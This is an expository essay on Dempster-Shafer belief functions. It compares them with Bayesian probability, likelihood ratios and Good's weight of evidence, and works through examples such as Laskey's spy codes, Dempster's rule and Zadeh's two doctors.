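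Bel measures how probable it is that the evidence proves a claim, so a small doubt can change it a lot. Wise and Henrion (2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, ask what happens if even a truthful Fred might be wrong, perhaps because he misheard the question or the temperature has changed since he looked. However small that chance is, his truthfulness no longer proves anything about ice, and Bel(icy) falls from 0.8 to 0. If a truthful Fred is wrong once in a thousand times, and p and q are both 0.5, the Bayesian probability of ice falls only from 0.900 to 0.899. Counting his mistakes along with his careless remarks solves the problem by lowering the 0.8 to 0.799, but then "truthful" has to mean "right on this occasion", and someone has to estimate how often a careful man is wrong.

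In *Belief Functions and Belief Maintenance in Artificial Intelligence*, Shenoy and Biswas (1990), who edited the journal issue containing Pearl's paper, considered the dispute between the two interpretations still open. But Pearl (1999) wrote in a message to colleagues that the proof interpretation had ended his struggle to understand the theory and shown him where belief functions would be useful.

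### Two messages with the same belief function

Kathryn Laskey, a decision analyst, raised a problem within Shafer's own canonical example. *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013) tells two stories about a spy who has to find out whether an enemy will attack at dawn. The spy learns that there will be an attack, or that there won't, or she learns nothing. She reports in one of two codes, chosen at random, with probability 1/3 for code 1 and 2/3 for code 2. The codes are the same in both stories except for one entry in code 1.

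| What the spy learned | Code 1, first story | Code 1, second story | Code 2, both stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | APPLE | APPLE | APPLE |
| No attack | CHERRY | BANANA | BANANA |
| Nothing | BANANA | BANANA | CHERRY |

In both stories we receive the word BANANA. Under code 2 it means that there will be no attack. Under code 1 it means in the first story that the spy learned nothing, and in the second that she either learned there will be no attack or learned nothing, which also leaves the question open. The belief function is therefore the same in both stories, with 2/3 on no attack and 1/3 on the whole frame.

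The two stories have different likelihood ratios. In the first, a spy who learned that there would be no attack sends BANANA with chance 2/3, and a spy who learned nothing sends it with chance 1/3, so the ratio is 2. In the second, a spy who learned that there would be no attack sends BANANA under either code, and the ratio is 3. If she was equally likely beforehand to have learned that there would be no attack or to have learned nothing, the probability that she learned there would be no attack is 2/3 in the first story and 3/4 in the second.

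This is a stronger objection than the one about circuits. Shafer can't answer it by pointing out that there is no evidence for a prior, because the second message is stronger under any prior that gives both possibilities some probability. He would have to say that no prior exists, known or unknown, and that a model nobody can construct doesn't constrain belief. Laskey sees the choice the same way. People who are content with equal degrees of belief in the two stories can probably accept the rest of the theory, including Dempster's rule. Those who think the second message gives more reason to expect no attack already disagree with Shafer about the example he uses to justify it.

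She also cites a result by the philosopher Peter Williams on when the theories agree. If each code matches the received word with just one thing the spy might have learned, the masses equal the Bayesian probabilities of those things, provided all of them were equally probable in advance. The first story meets the condition about the codes, but the second does not.

### Is Bel a lower bound on a probability?

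Bel(A) and Pl(A) can fail to bound an unknown probability of A, although many readers treat them as its lowest and highest possible values. After Fred's report, the interval for ice runs from 0.8 to 1, but the Bayesian probability of ice is 0.5 with a prior of 0.1, and 0.08 with a prior of 0.01. Bel would be a lower bound if the probability that Fred was truthful were still 0.8 after he spoke, but that depends on the prior.

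The bounding idea has its own theory, in which a person who can't settle on one probability distribution can work with a set of them. The lower probability of A is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives to A. Williams, who reviewed Shafer's 1976 book, and the statistician Peter Walley both favoured a theory of this kind and explained lower probabilities as betting rates. The philosopher Isaac Levi instead described such a set as indecision among its members. As the two linked coin tosses showed, the lower probabilities of such a set don't always form a belief function.

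Pearl shows that the sets that fail include an ordinary kind of partial knowledge, in which we know how often evidence appears under each hypothesis but have no prior. Take a medical test that is positive for 90 per cent of ill people and 20 per cent of healthy ones. If we know nothing about how common the illness is, any one of the four combinations of health and test result could have a probability of 0. However, the probability of a positive result is at least 0.2 and that of a negative result at least 0.1. The test is right with probability at least 0.8 and wrong with probability at least 0.1. Each of these four claims covers two combinations. Since no single combination has any mass, each pair would need mass equal to its whole lower bound. These masses add up to 1.2, but the total must be 1.

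Different sets of probability distributions can also share a belief function. In *Is Shafer General Bayes?* (2013), the statistician Paul Black compares two tosses of a coin that lands heads at least half the time with two tosses of a coin that is either fair or two-headed, with an unknown probability of each. The two sets of distributions give every event the same lower and upper probability, so they produce the same belief function. A gamble that pays $1 for exactly one head, loses $2 for two tails and loses 10 cents for two heads always has a negative expected value with the second coin. With the first coin its expected value can be positive, and is about 18 cents if heads has probability 2/3. Black concludes that belief functions don't distinguish between sets of distributions that lead to different decisions.

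Shafer takes these results as evidence against reading Bel as a bound, a reading he had never proposed. In *Constructive Probability* he argues that it is unfair to test a theory on a problem already translated into the language of another. His reason is that nobody really knows that chance generates the truth according to one of a given set of probability laws, so choosing the set is already a first step in one way of judging evidence. This reply is fair for the cases about burglars and witnesses but weaker for the medical test, where a laboratory can measure the error rates as frequencies.

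Shafer also argues that there may be no true probability to bound, which is why he dropped the name "lower probability". The engineer Enrique Ruspini tried to supply one in *The Logical Foundations of Evidential Reasoning* (1986). His model separates the state of the world from what a person knows about it, and in it Bel(A) is both the probability that A is provable and a lower bound on the probability that A is true. Applied to the Betty example, the model needs a probability that a tree falls on the car and a probability for each thing she might say. Shafer objects that there is no evidence for these numbers, and that speculation about them would swamp the little evidence there is. "There is no P(A)," he writes. He concludes that the set of distributions above a belief function has no conceptual significance when the link between evidence and claim is transitory. Pearl tends to agree with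 him on this point.

The two readings also give different results when new information arrives. In an example from *Constructive Probability*, the police trace a burglar to a rooming house with five roomers, and the evidence gives 0.95 to the claim that one of them is the burglar. Then two roomers produce airtight alibis. With belief functions, the whole 0.95 passes to the other three, because if the trace was sound, the burglar must be among them.

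The trace can also be represented by the set of all probability distributions that give the five roomers a total of at least 0.95. Some of these distributions give all of that probability to the two roomers with alibis. After conditioning on the alibis, the lower probability that the burglar is one of the other three is therefore 0, the same as it would be without the trace. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proved more generally, in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, that Shafer's interval after new information always lies within the interval from conditioning every distribution in the set.

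Someone who prefers sets of distributions can avoid the 0 by assuming that the five roomers are equally likely to be the burglar. The lower probability that one of the remaining three did it is then 0.57 / 0.62, or about 0.92. But Shafer points out that this brings back prior probabilities and makes the answer depend on how many people live in the house. If four of the five have alibis, the lower probability that the fifth did it is about 0.79. If 19 of 20 roomers have alibis, it is about 0.49 for the last one, while the degree of belief that he did it stays at 0.95.

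Shafer presents this stability as an advantage, and it is one if the alibis have no bearing on whether the trace was sound. But a detective who had cleared 19 of the 20 roomers might well start to doubt that the burglar lived there.

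## How strong one item of evidence is: degree of support, likelihood ratio and posterior

A doctor who says that a test result supports a diagnosis may mean that the diagnosis is now probable, or only that it is more probable than before. Shafer's degree of belief instead measures how much belief the result would justify if it were the only evidence.

Suppose a test is positive for 90 per cent of people who have an illness and 10 per cent of those who don't, and that 1 per cent of the people who take it are ill. Among 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Only 9 of the 108 people with a positive result are ill, so the posterior probability of illness is 0.083. A positive result is still fairly strong evidence of illness, because its likelihood ratio of 9 raises the odds on illness from 1:99 to 1:11.

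The posterior is low because the illness is rare, which has nothing to do with the test. The likelihood ratio is therefore the fair counterpart to Shafer's degree of belief, since both leave out the prior. But the likelihood ratio runs from 0 to infinity, while a degree of belief runs from 0 to 1, so we need a way to convert one into the other.

### Good's weight of evidence

The British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, measured the strength of evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Good's *Weight of Evidence*, a survey he presented in 1983, explains why. The weight of an item in a trial can depend only on how probable the item is if the accused is guilty and how probable it is if the accused is innocent. The final probability of guilt should in turn depend only on that weight and the initial probability. It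 follows that the weight must increase with the likelihood ratio, and taking the logarithm makes the weights of successive items add up:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence.

Subtracting the prior probability from the posterior is a poor way to measure the strength of evidence. An increase of 1/4 requires a likelihood ratio of only 3 if the prior is 1/2, but conclusive evidence if the prior is 3/4.

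Turing called the unit of weight a ban when the logarithm has base 10, and a tenth of it a deciban. Turing (2015), *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which he wrote during the war, gives the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. The man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and the man's bedroom was on the ground floor. Turing's figures for these facts give likelihood ratios of 8/3, 12/5 and 10. If the facts are independent both among people who die of heart failure and among people who die of other causes, the ratios multiply to 64, and the weights of 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans add up to 18.1. I. J. Good thought that one deciban, a ratio of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive.

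Good's weights can also be negative. If a loaded die shows a six one third of the time, a six has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of loading, or 3 decibans. Any other number has a ratio of 4/5, or about −1 deciban.

### Shafer's weight and the conversion

Shafer's 1976 book has a weight of evidence too. If a simple support function gives a claim a degree of support s, Shafer defines the weight as

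w = −log(1 − s).

Suppose two independent witnesses support the same claim with degrees 0.5 and 0.8. Belief stays uncommitted only if both are unreliable, so the uncommitted mass is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and together they support the claim to degree 0.9. Uncommitted masses multiply, so their logarithms add. If the weight of evidence w is the negative natural logarithm of the uncommitted mass, the two witnesses have weights of 0.69 and 1.61, and the sum, 2.30, is the weight for 0.9. Wang (2013) explains in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* why the degree of support s must equal 1 − e^(−w), apart from the choice of unit, if weights add and witnesses combine in this way. Complete support (s = 1) would need an infinite weight.

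Good took the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and Shafer took the logarithm of the uncommitted mass. Fred's report of ice shows how they are related. Combining it with a prior p by Dempster's rule gave a degree of belief in ice of p / (0.2 + 0.8p). With any degree of support s in place of his 0.8, the claim gets p / (1 − s + sp) and its opposite gets (1 − p)(1 − s) / (1 − s + sp). The posterior odds are therefore

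p / [(1 − p)(1 − s)] = prior odds × 1 / (1 − s).

A degree of support s for a claim multiplies the claim's odds by 1/(1 − s), as a likelihood ratio of that size would. Shafer's weight of evidence, −log(1 − s), is the logarithm of that ratio, so it equals Good's weight of evidence.

| Degree of support s | Equivalent likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans | Posterior from prior 0.5 | Posterior from prior 0.01 |
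|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 7.0 | 0.83 | 0.048 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.91 | 0.092 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 17.0 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

Shafer's degree of support of 0.2 for the quarry story corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.25, or about one deciban, which is barely perceptible evidence by Good's standard. The Bayesian who reached a probability of 0.2 with a likelihood ratio of 6 found the neighbour much more convincing than Shafer did. The positive test, with a likelihood ratio of 9, corresponds to a degree of support of 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89.

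Fred's reliability of 0.8 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 5 if he always says "icy" when he is careless, which is in effect the assumption behind Dempster's rule. If he says "icy" only half the time when careless, the Bayesian ratio is 9. In this model, 1/(1 − s) is the smallest likelihood ratio consistent with a witness's reliability s.

Good does not seem to have noticed the connection. In his survey he remarks that he has "not yet understood" Shafer's theory.

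### Belief as probability and belief as evidence

Halpern and Fagin (1992), in *Two views of belief*, distinguish two ways to understand a belief function: as a generalised probability, used when we know the probabilities of some sets but not of all their subsets, or as a representation of evidence. They argue that many of the theory's reported problems come from confusing the two.

Dempster's rule makes sense for combining independent items of evidence, but not for combining a probability with itself. Suppose 30 per cent of the boxes in a warehouse contain lamps, and the rest contain clocks or radios in unknown proportions. For a box picked at random, the mass on {lamp} is 0.3 and the mass on {clock, radio} is 0.7, and these masses are probabilities. If two clerks independently count the boxes and both report these shares, the probability of a lamp is still 0.3, but combining the reports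 by Dempster's rule would wrongly give 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 0.16. Now suppose the masses instead describe two independent clues about one particular box, each favouring "not a lamp" by a ratio of 7 to 3. Together the clues favour it by 49 to 9, so 0.16 correctly describes their joint force.

Halpern and Fagin regard evidence as a function that takes any prior probability and returns a posterior. To write it down, they use normalised likelihoods. For each hypothesis, we divide the probability of the observation under that hypothesis by the sum of its probabilities under all the hypotheses. The positive test gives

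0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9 for illness and 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1 for health.

A test that is positive for 45 per cent of ill people and 5 per cent of healthy people gives the same two numbers, because only the ratio matters. Combining them with the prior by Dempster's rule gives

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 / 0.108 = 0.083,

the same as counting people did. Halpern and Fagin proved that the rule always agrees with Bayes' theorem when it combines a prior with normalised likelihoods. Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, reach the same result by treating the prior as the first item of evidence and each new observation as a further one. The expert system PROSPECTOR simply multiplied likelihood ratios, and *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (2013) identifies this too as a special case of Dempster's rule.

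The evidence numbers 0.9 and 0.1 sum to one, so they are easy to mistake for probabilities. Telling a patient with a positive result that the probability of illness is 0.9 ignores how rare the illness is. This mistake is called the base-rate error. The probability would be 0.9 only if half the people tested were ill.

The mistake can be much larger. Halpern and Pucella's *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* describes a coin drawn from a barrel that holds one double-headed coin and a billion fair ones. The coin lands heads 20 times in a row. The likelihood ratio in favour of the double-headed coin is 2²⁰, or about a million, so the evidence number for that hypothesis is 0.999999. But the odds are still about 950 to 1 that the coin is fair. The two possibilities become about equally probable after 30 heads in a row.

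### Evidence on both sides

For the positive test, normalised likelihoods put 0.9 on illness and 0.1 on health, while the method in Shafer's book would put 0.89 on illness and leave 0.11 uncommitted. Both multiply any prior odds by 9, but they give different results when evidence conflicts and there is no prior.

Suppose the patient takes the test again, independently, and it is negative. This result has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of health, so it cancels the positive one, and normalised likelihoods give 0.5 to each side. If we convert each result into a simple support function and then combine them, we get 0.47 for illness, 0.47 for health and 0.06 uncommitted. But if we multiply the likelihoods first and then convert, the ratio is 1 and all the mass stays on the whole frame. Shafer later gave up his conversion of likelihoods because the answer depends on the order of these steps.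 *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence* (Walley, 1987) works out which conversions avoid such inconsistencies and also agree with Bayes' rule, and normalised likelihoods are among them.

It may still seem an advantage to record that there is strong evidence on both sides, which Good's weight does not do, since it is zero after the two results, just as it was before either. In a comment printed with Good's survey, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld recalls that the economist John Maynard Keynes used "weight" differently. For Keynes, weight grows with the total of favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability reflects the difference between them. The uncommitted mass is like Keynes's weight in reverse, since it shrinks as evidence accumulates on either side.

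In this example, though, the extra record makes little difference. A positive third test brings the degree of belief in illness to 0.90, compared with 0.89 if it had been the only test. A Bayesian would multiply the odds by 9 in either case. Keynes's total would matter more to somebody deciding whether to collect further evidence, and Seidenfeld interprets Keynes's question as being about that decision.

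Wang objects to how Shafer's degrees of belief behave in the long run. Suppose 60 per cent of a series of independent outcomes support a claim, the rest support its opposite, and each has a weight of 0.1. After 100 outcomes the weights are 6 for and 4 against, which gives the claim a degree of belief of 0.88. After 1,000 outcomes the degree of belief is practically 1. Wang argues that it should approach 0.6, because Shafer, in his book, identifies an additive belief function with a chance, and a chance with a long-run proportion.

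This counts against the book's identification of beliefs with chances, but it doesn't show a problem with the weights. A Bayesian who began at even odds would also reach 0.88 and then almost 1, because the claim is either true or false and the evidence increasingly favours it. Estimating the proportion itself requires a frame of possible proportions. Wang considers that remedy unattractive because somebody has to list the proportions in advance.

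### Where the conversion stops

The formula 1/(1 − s) applies when the evidence supports one claim and nothing else. The smudged theft note had four focal sets, and the plausibilities of Ann, Bob and Cal were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If an investigator adds a prior over the three suspects, Dempster's rule multiplies each suspect's prior by their plausibility, which is the total mass compatible with that suspect. The note then works like likelihoods in the ratio 8 : 7 : 6, so equal priors become 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29.

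Other mass functions have the same effect. One with 0.125 on {Ann}, 0.125 on {Ann, Bob} and 0.75 on the whole frame gives plausibilities of 1, 0.875 and 0.75, which are in the same proportions, so it leads to the same posterior from every prior. But its degree of belief in Ann's guilt is 0.125, while the note's was 0.3. The likelihoods therefore don't determine Shafer's degree of belief, which makes no difference to somebody who has a prior for each suspect. This is one reason to take seriously Pearl's view that simpler likelihood-based methods challenge belief functions as a way of describing evidence.

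Likelihoods have their own problem when a claim covers several possibilities. In an example from *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, Alice has a double-headed coin and a coin that lands heads three times in four, and Bob has a fair coin. One of the three coins is tossed and lands heads. The normalised likelihoods are 4/9 and 3/9 for Alice's coins and 2/9 for Bob's, but adding the first two to get 7/9 for "it was Alice's coin" is not justified.

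The probability of heads is between 3/4 and 1 if Alice tossed one of her coins, depending on how she chooses between them, and 1/2 if Bob tossed his. The evidence number for Alice therefore lies between 0.6 and 0.67. Getting a single number requires a probability for each of her coins, given that she made the toss. The likelihood ratio for a claim against its opposite depends on prior probabilities unless the claim and its opposite each fix the probability of the evidence. Good accepted this and wrote that, in general, the ratio has a meaning only for a Bayesian.

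For much everyday evidence, nobody has any likelihoods. For example, no records show how often elderly neighbours say a house was a quarry office when it was not. I. J. Good thought that people could still judge the likelihood ratio directly. In *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (2003), he conceded that most weights of evidence in a trial are very imprecise. He proposed giving each one a bell-shaped distribution, which a juror could specify by naming its quartiles.

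If a juror puts each of two independent items of evidence at 7 decibans, with quartiles at 4 and 10, their total is 14 decibans, with quartiles at about 9.8 and 18.2. The combined likelihood ratio is then about 25, with a 50% chance of being between 9 and 67. The quartiles allow for a vague judgement, but the juror still has to judge how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

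## Combining items of evidence, including items that conflict

To combine independent items of evidence, a juror who follows Good adds up their weights. Belief functions have their own method, Dempster's rule. It works for any two mass functions on the same frame, including ones like the theft note's that support several overlapping claims. It has four steps:

1. Multiply each mass in one function by each mass in the other.
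2. Assign each product to the possibilities that the two sets share.
3. If the two sets share no possibility, they contradict each other. Add up all the products of this kind to get the conflict, K, and discard them.
4. Divide the remaining products by 1 − K, so that they again sum to one.

As a formula, for any non-empty set A,

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over every B and C whose shared part is A] / (1 − K).

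Suppose a colleague says that Ann was with her when the money disappeared, and we give this alibi a reliability of 0.6. We then assign 0.6 to {Bob, Cal} and 0.4 to the whole frame. The table shows how the alibi combines with the smudged note.

| Note | Alibi sound: {Bob, Cal}, 0.6 | Alibi worthless: whole frame, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| {Ann}, 0.3 | conflict, 0.18 | {Ann}, 0.12 |
| {Bob, Cal}, 0.2 | {Bob, Cal}, 0.12 | {Bob, Cal}, 0.08 |
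| {Ann, Bob}, 0.1 | {Bob}, 0.06 | {Ann, Bob}, 0.04 |
| Whole frame, 0.4 | {Bob, Cal}, 0.24 | whole frame, 0.16 |

The conflict is 0.18, so we divide the other values by 0.82. {Ann} ends up with 0.146, {Bob} with 0.073, {Bob, Cal} with 0.537, {Ann, Bob} with 0.049 and the whole frame with 0.195. The degree of belief in Ann's guilt falls from 0.3 to about 0.15. There is now some belief in Bob's guilt, although neither item gave any on its own, because only Bob is left if the note reads "it wasn't Cal" and the alibi is sound.

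Shafer explains how to combine items of evidence using an example of coded messages. If two senders pick their codes independently, the chance of any pair of codes is the product of their separate chances, and the truth lies in the overlap of the two decoded statements. If a pair of codes produces a contradiction, the senders can't have used it, so we remove it and rescale the chances of the remaining pairs. Shafer's *Probability Judgement in Artificial Intelligence* describes this as forming a product measure and then conditioning it. The conditioning applies to the codes, not to the possibilities in the frame.

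### Two witnesses who agree or disagree

Dora says that a traffic light was red, and we give her a reliability of 0.8. Ed, whose reliability is 0.5, says the same. Their uncommitted masses, 0.2 and 0.5, multiply to 0.1, so the degree of belief that the light was red is 0.9. This is Hooper's rule for concurrent testimony, a special case of Dempster's rule. Now suppose Ed says instead that the light was not red.

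| | Ed reliable, 0.5 | Ed unreliable, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dora reliable, 0.8 | conflict, 0.4 | red, 0.4 |
| Dora unreliable, 0.2 | not red, 0.1 | nothing proved, 0.1 |

After we discard the conflict and divide by 0.6, the masses are 0.667 for red, 0.167 for not red and 0.167 uncommitted. The disagreement also lowers the degree of belief that Dora is reliable from 0.8 to 0.667, and that Ed is reliable from 0.5 to 0.167. In Bayesian terms, Dora's report has a likelihood ratio of 5 for red and Ed's has a ratio of 2 against it, which combine to 2.5 for red. The plausibilities of red and not red, 0.833 and 0.333, have the same ratio, so a given prior leads to the same posterior by either method.

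*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) reports a simulation of two conflicting sources, one giving a claim 0.8 support and the other giving 0.3 support against it. The program drew at random whether each source had decisive evidence and discarded every draw in which both did. In 73.59 per cent of the remaining draws, only the source in favour had decisive evidence. Dempster's rule gives 73.68 per cent.

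The rule takes account of contradictions between witnesses but not of coincidences. Suppose a hundred people were in a building, and Dora and Ed separately name the same one as the thief. If unreliable witnesses name people at random, two of them will rarely name the same innocent person. With equal priors for all hundred people, the Bayesian probability that Dora and Ed are right is 0.998. Hooper's rule still gives 0.9 because, as with Fred and the icy street, it leaves out what an unreliable witness would be likely to say. The omission matters more here, because agreement on an unlikely detail is often the best reason to believe two witnesses. Even a rough guess about how unreliable witnesses choose a name would raise the answer well above 0.9, unless the witnesses had some common reason to suspect that person.

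### Conditioning as a special case

Learning something for certain amounts to receiving a mass function that puts all its mass on one set. If Bob turns out to have been abroad, for example, the new function puts mass 1 on {Ann, Cal}. Combining it with the note by Dempster's rule moves each of the note's masses to whatever is left of its set without Bob. {Ann} and {Ann, Bob} both become {Ann}, which gets 0.4. {Bob, Cal} becomes {Cal} and keeps its 0.2, and the whole frame becomes {Ann, Cal} with 0.4. In general, after learning that the truth lies in B,

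Pl(A|B) = Pl(A and B) / Pl(B).

Dempster's rule of conditioning is the Bayesian formula with plausibility in place of probability. If all the masses are on single possibilities, plausibility equals probability and the rule becomes ordinary conditioning. A Bayesian can therefore use Dempster's rule to condition a probability distribution and get the same result.

When a belief function isn't a probability function, conditioning it by Dempster's rule can give a result that conflicts with what we know about chances. In *Total Belief Theorem and Generalized Bayes' Theorem*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han describe an urn in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball and tells us that it isn't black. Dempster's rule moves the 2/3 assigned to {black, yellow} to {yellow}, which leaves exactly 1/3 on red. But if the urn has no yellow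 balls, the ball must be red, and if it has no black ones, the probability of red is 1/3. So the probability of red can be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Dezert and colleagues prefer a conditioning formula by Fagin and Halpern that gives this interval.

The objection is right about the urn. The masses came from the chance of drawing each ball, and news about the drawn ball is relevant to that chance. If most of the balls are black, a ball that isn't black is probably red. But Bob's trip abroad is irrelevant to how the expert reads a smudged note. Dempster's rule fits the second case because the new information and the old uncertainty are independent.

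### What independence requires

Dempster's rule multiplies masses, which makes sense only for independent items of evidence. Shafer explains that the items should come from separate "small worlds of experience", so that the possible reasons one is misleading are unrelated to the possible reasons the other is. When he worked out which part of his house was older, he treated the slight footing under the oak floor and the stubs of rafters in the attic as independent clues. He admitted that someone else might suspect that one basic misunderstanding about houses had led him to misread both.

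The frame also has to be detailed enough to show how the items interact. Shafer returns to Sherlock Holmes and imagines one clue that a burglary was an inside job and another that the burglar was tall. To add some figures, suppose the first clue has strength 0.6 and the second, that the burglar reached a high shelf, has strength 0.7. On a frame that records only whether the burglar was an insider and whether they were tall, the degree of belief that they were tall is 0.7. But an insider might have known where to find a stool, which would weaken the second clue, and this frame cannot represent that.

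The shelf then shows only that the burglar was tall or used a stool, so the frame has to include the possibility of a stool. On this larger frame, the degree of belief that the burglar was tall is 0, because an insider with a stool fits all the evidence. If we later learn that the burglar was an outsider, who had no stool, that degree of belief returns to 0.7. On the smaller frame, it would have been 0.7 whether the burglar was an insider or an outsider.

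Items of evidence can also depend on each other because they share a source. Suppose two neighbours tell us that a road is closed, and both heard it from the same postman. The postman is reliable with probability 0.8, and each neighbour repeats him faithfully with probability 0.9. Hooper's rule for successive testimony multiplies the reliabilities along the chain, so each neighbour's report alone supports the closure to degree 0.72. If we combine the two reports as if they were independent, we get 1 − 0.28² = 0.92, but this counts the postman's reliability twice. The independent uncertainties are the postman's reliability and the faithfulness of each neighbour. The road is certainly closed if the postman is reliable and at least one neighbour is faithful, which has probability 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79.

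Shafer handles dependent evidence by re-sorting it into independent items. Shenoy (2023), in *On Distinct Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, agrees. He warns that if people invent variants of Dempster's rule for dependent evidence, they will need another rule to choose among the variants. Following Dempster, he formally defines two belief functions as distinct if the random quantities behind them are independent. In practice many belief functions have no such quantities behind them, so he suggests checking that no uncertain knowledge is counted twice. Counting a certainty twice does no harm, because combining the certainty that the thief was Ann or Bob with itself changes nothing.

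Sometimes nobody can sort the evidence into independent items. Marco Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule by replacing the products with any joint distribution that preserves each source's own probabilities. If we know only that Dora and Ed are reliable with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the probability that at least one of them is reliable could be anything from 0.8 to 1. When they agree, Hooper's rule gives 0.9 because it assumes that their reliability is independent.

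The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Shafer offered only intuition for judging independence, while Bayesian theory supplies "the machinery for deciding whether the data are mutually independent". A Bayesian calls two items independent, given a hypothesis, if the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities. Shafer replied that Bayesians also rely on intuition, but at a different point. Thomas Bayes justified conditioning by considering a bet on A that is called off if B fails. To keep the same odds after learning B, a person has to judge that the way they learned it has no bearing on the uncertainties in the bet, and the probability calculus cannot settle that.

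I. J. Good's juror also has to judge that two items are independent before adding their weights, so Shafer is right that both theories begin with intuition. But a Bayesian can express partial dependence directly, by judging how likely the second neighbour is to report the closure if the first has done so and the road is open. A user of Dempster's rule has to identify independent uncertainties underlying the reports or give up the rule.

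Shafer later came close to conceding that this limits the rule. His *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) restates independence as a set of judgements that one fact is irrelevant to another, and says it is easy to construct examples where those judgements are "unreasonable or clearly wrong". Frans Voorbraak had already used Shafer's own coded messages to clarify what the rule requires in *On the justification of Dempster's rule of combination* (1991), and concluded that its range of application is rather limited. In *Combining Unreliable Pieces of Evidence* (1995), he went further and called the rule invalid because applying it involves unrealistic hidden assumptions. He also objected that it can fail to support conclusions that people find intuitively acceptable.

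A small example shows what such a complaint might be about. One item of evidence assigns mass 0.5 to {Ann} and 0.5 to {Bob, Cal}. Another assigns 0.5 to {Ann, Bob} and 0.5 to {Cal}. Dempster's rule gives each suspect 1/3, even though one item assigns mass to Ann alone, the other assigns mass to Cal alone, and neither assigns any to Bob alone. If we split the mass on each pair equally between its members before combining, Ann and Cal get 0.4 each and Bob gets 0.2. But Shafer rejects that split, and a Bayesian who read the plausibilities as likelihoods would also get 1/3 for each suspect from equal priors. So this case should worry only someone who thinks that mass on a pair should be split equally between its members.

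Nic Wilson's *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) supports Dempster's rule by proving that it is the only combination rule that satisfies two fairly simple assumptions about how such a rule should behave. Anyone who rejects the rule for independent evidence therefore has to reject at least one of those assumptions.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. Two doctors examine a patient who must have meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One gives meningitis 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The doctors agree only on a tumour, for which the product of their masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict is the remaining 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, so the rule makes a tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

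However, ordinary probability gives the same answer. A Bayesian who takes one doctor's figures as a prior and the other's as normalised likelihoods multiplies them to get 0 for meningitis, 0.0001 for a tumour and 0 for concussion. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a tumour probability 1. So the example doesn't favour Bayesian probability over belief functions.

The result comes from the zeros, because a doctor who gives concussion 0 claims to have ruled it out completely. If one doctor really has ruled out concussion and the other has ruled out meningitis, the patient has a tumour, however unlikely it seemed at first. Most people who hear the story don't believe this, because they suspect one of the doctors is wrong. If each doctor moves just 0.001 from their favoured diagnosis to the one they had ruled out, the probability of a tumour falls from 1 to 0.05, and meningitis and concussion get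 0.48 each. Xu and colleagues recommend testing results with small changes like this.

### Discounting

Shafer's book offers another way to allow for a doctor who may be wrong. We discount a mass function by multiplying every mass by the source's reliability α and adding the remaining 1 − α to the whole frame. If α is 0.9 for both doctors, one doctor's discounted function assigns 0.891 to meningitis, 0.009 to a tumour and 0.1 to the whole frame. The other doctor's function assigns the same masses, with concussion in place of meningitis.

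| Discount for each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain only if both doctors are assumed to be infallible. Allowing a one per cent chance that each is unreliable lowers the belief in a tumour to about 0.01. With a 10 per cent discount, the combined result in effect implies that at least one doctor was unreliable, but not which one.

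In 2005 Rolf Haenni defended Dempster's rule by arguing that Zadeh's surprising result comes from a poor model of the doctors, not from the rule. A worked version for statistical software, R Project's *Zadeh Example*, gives meningitis and concussion about 0.495 each and a tumour 0.01, after rescaling their plausibilities to sum to one. Haenni's argument is a good answer to Zadeh, since few people would trust a doctor completely. It also means that the rule is unsafe when opinions are entered without any allowance for error, as may happen in a computer program that collects reports from many sources.

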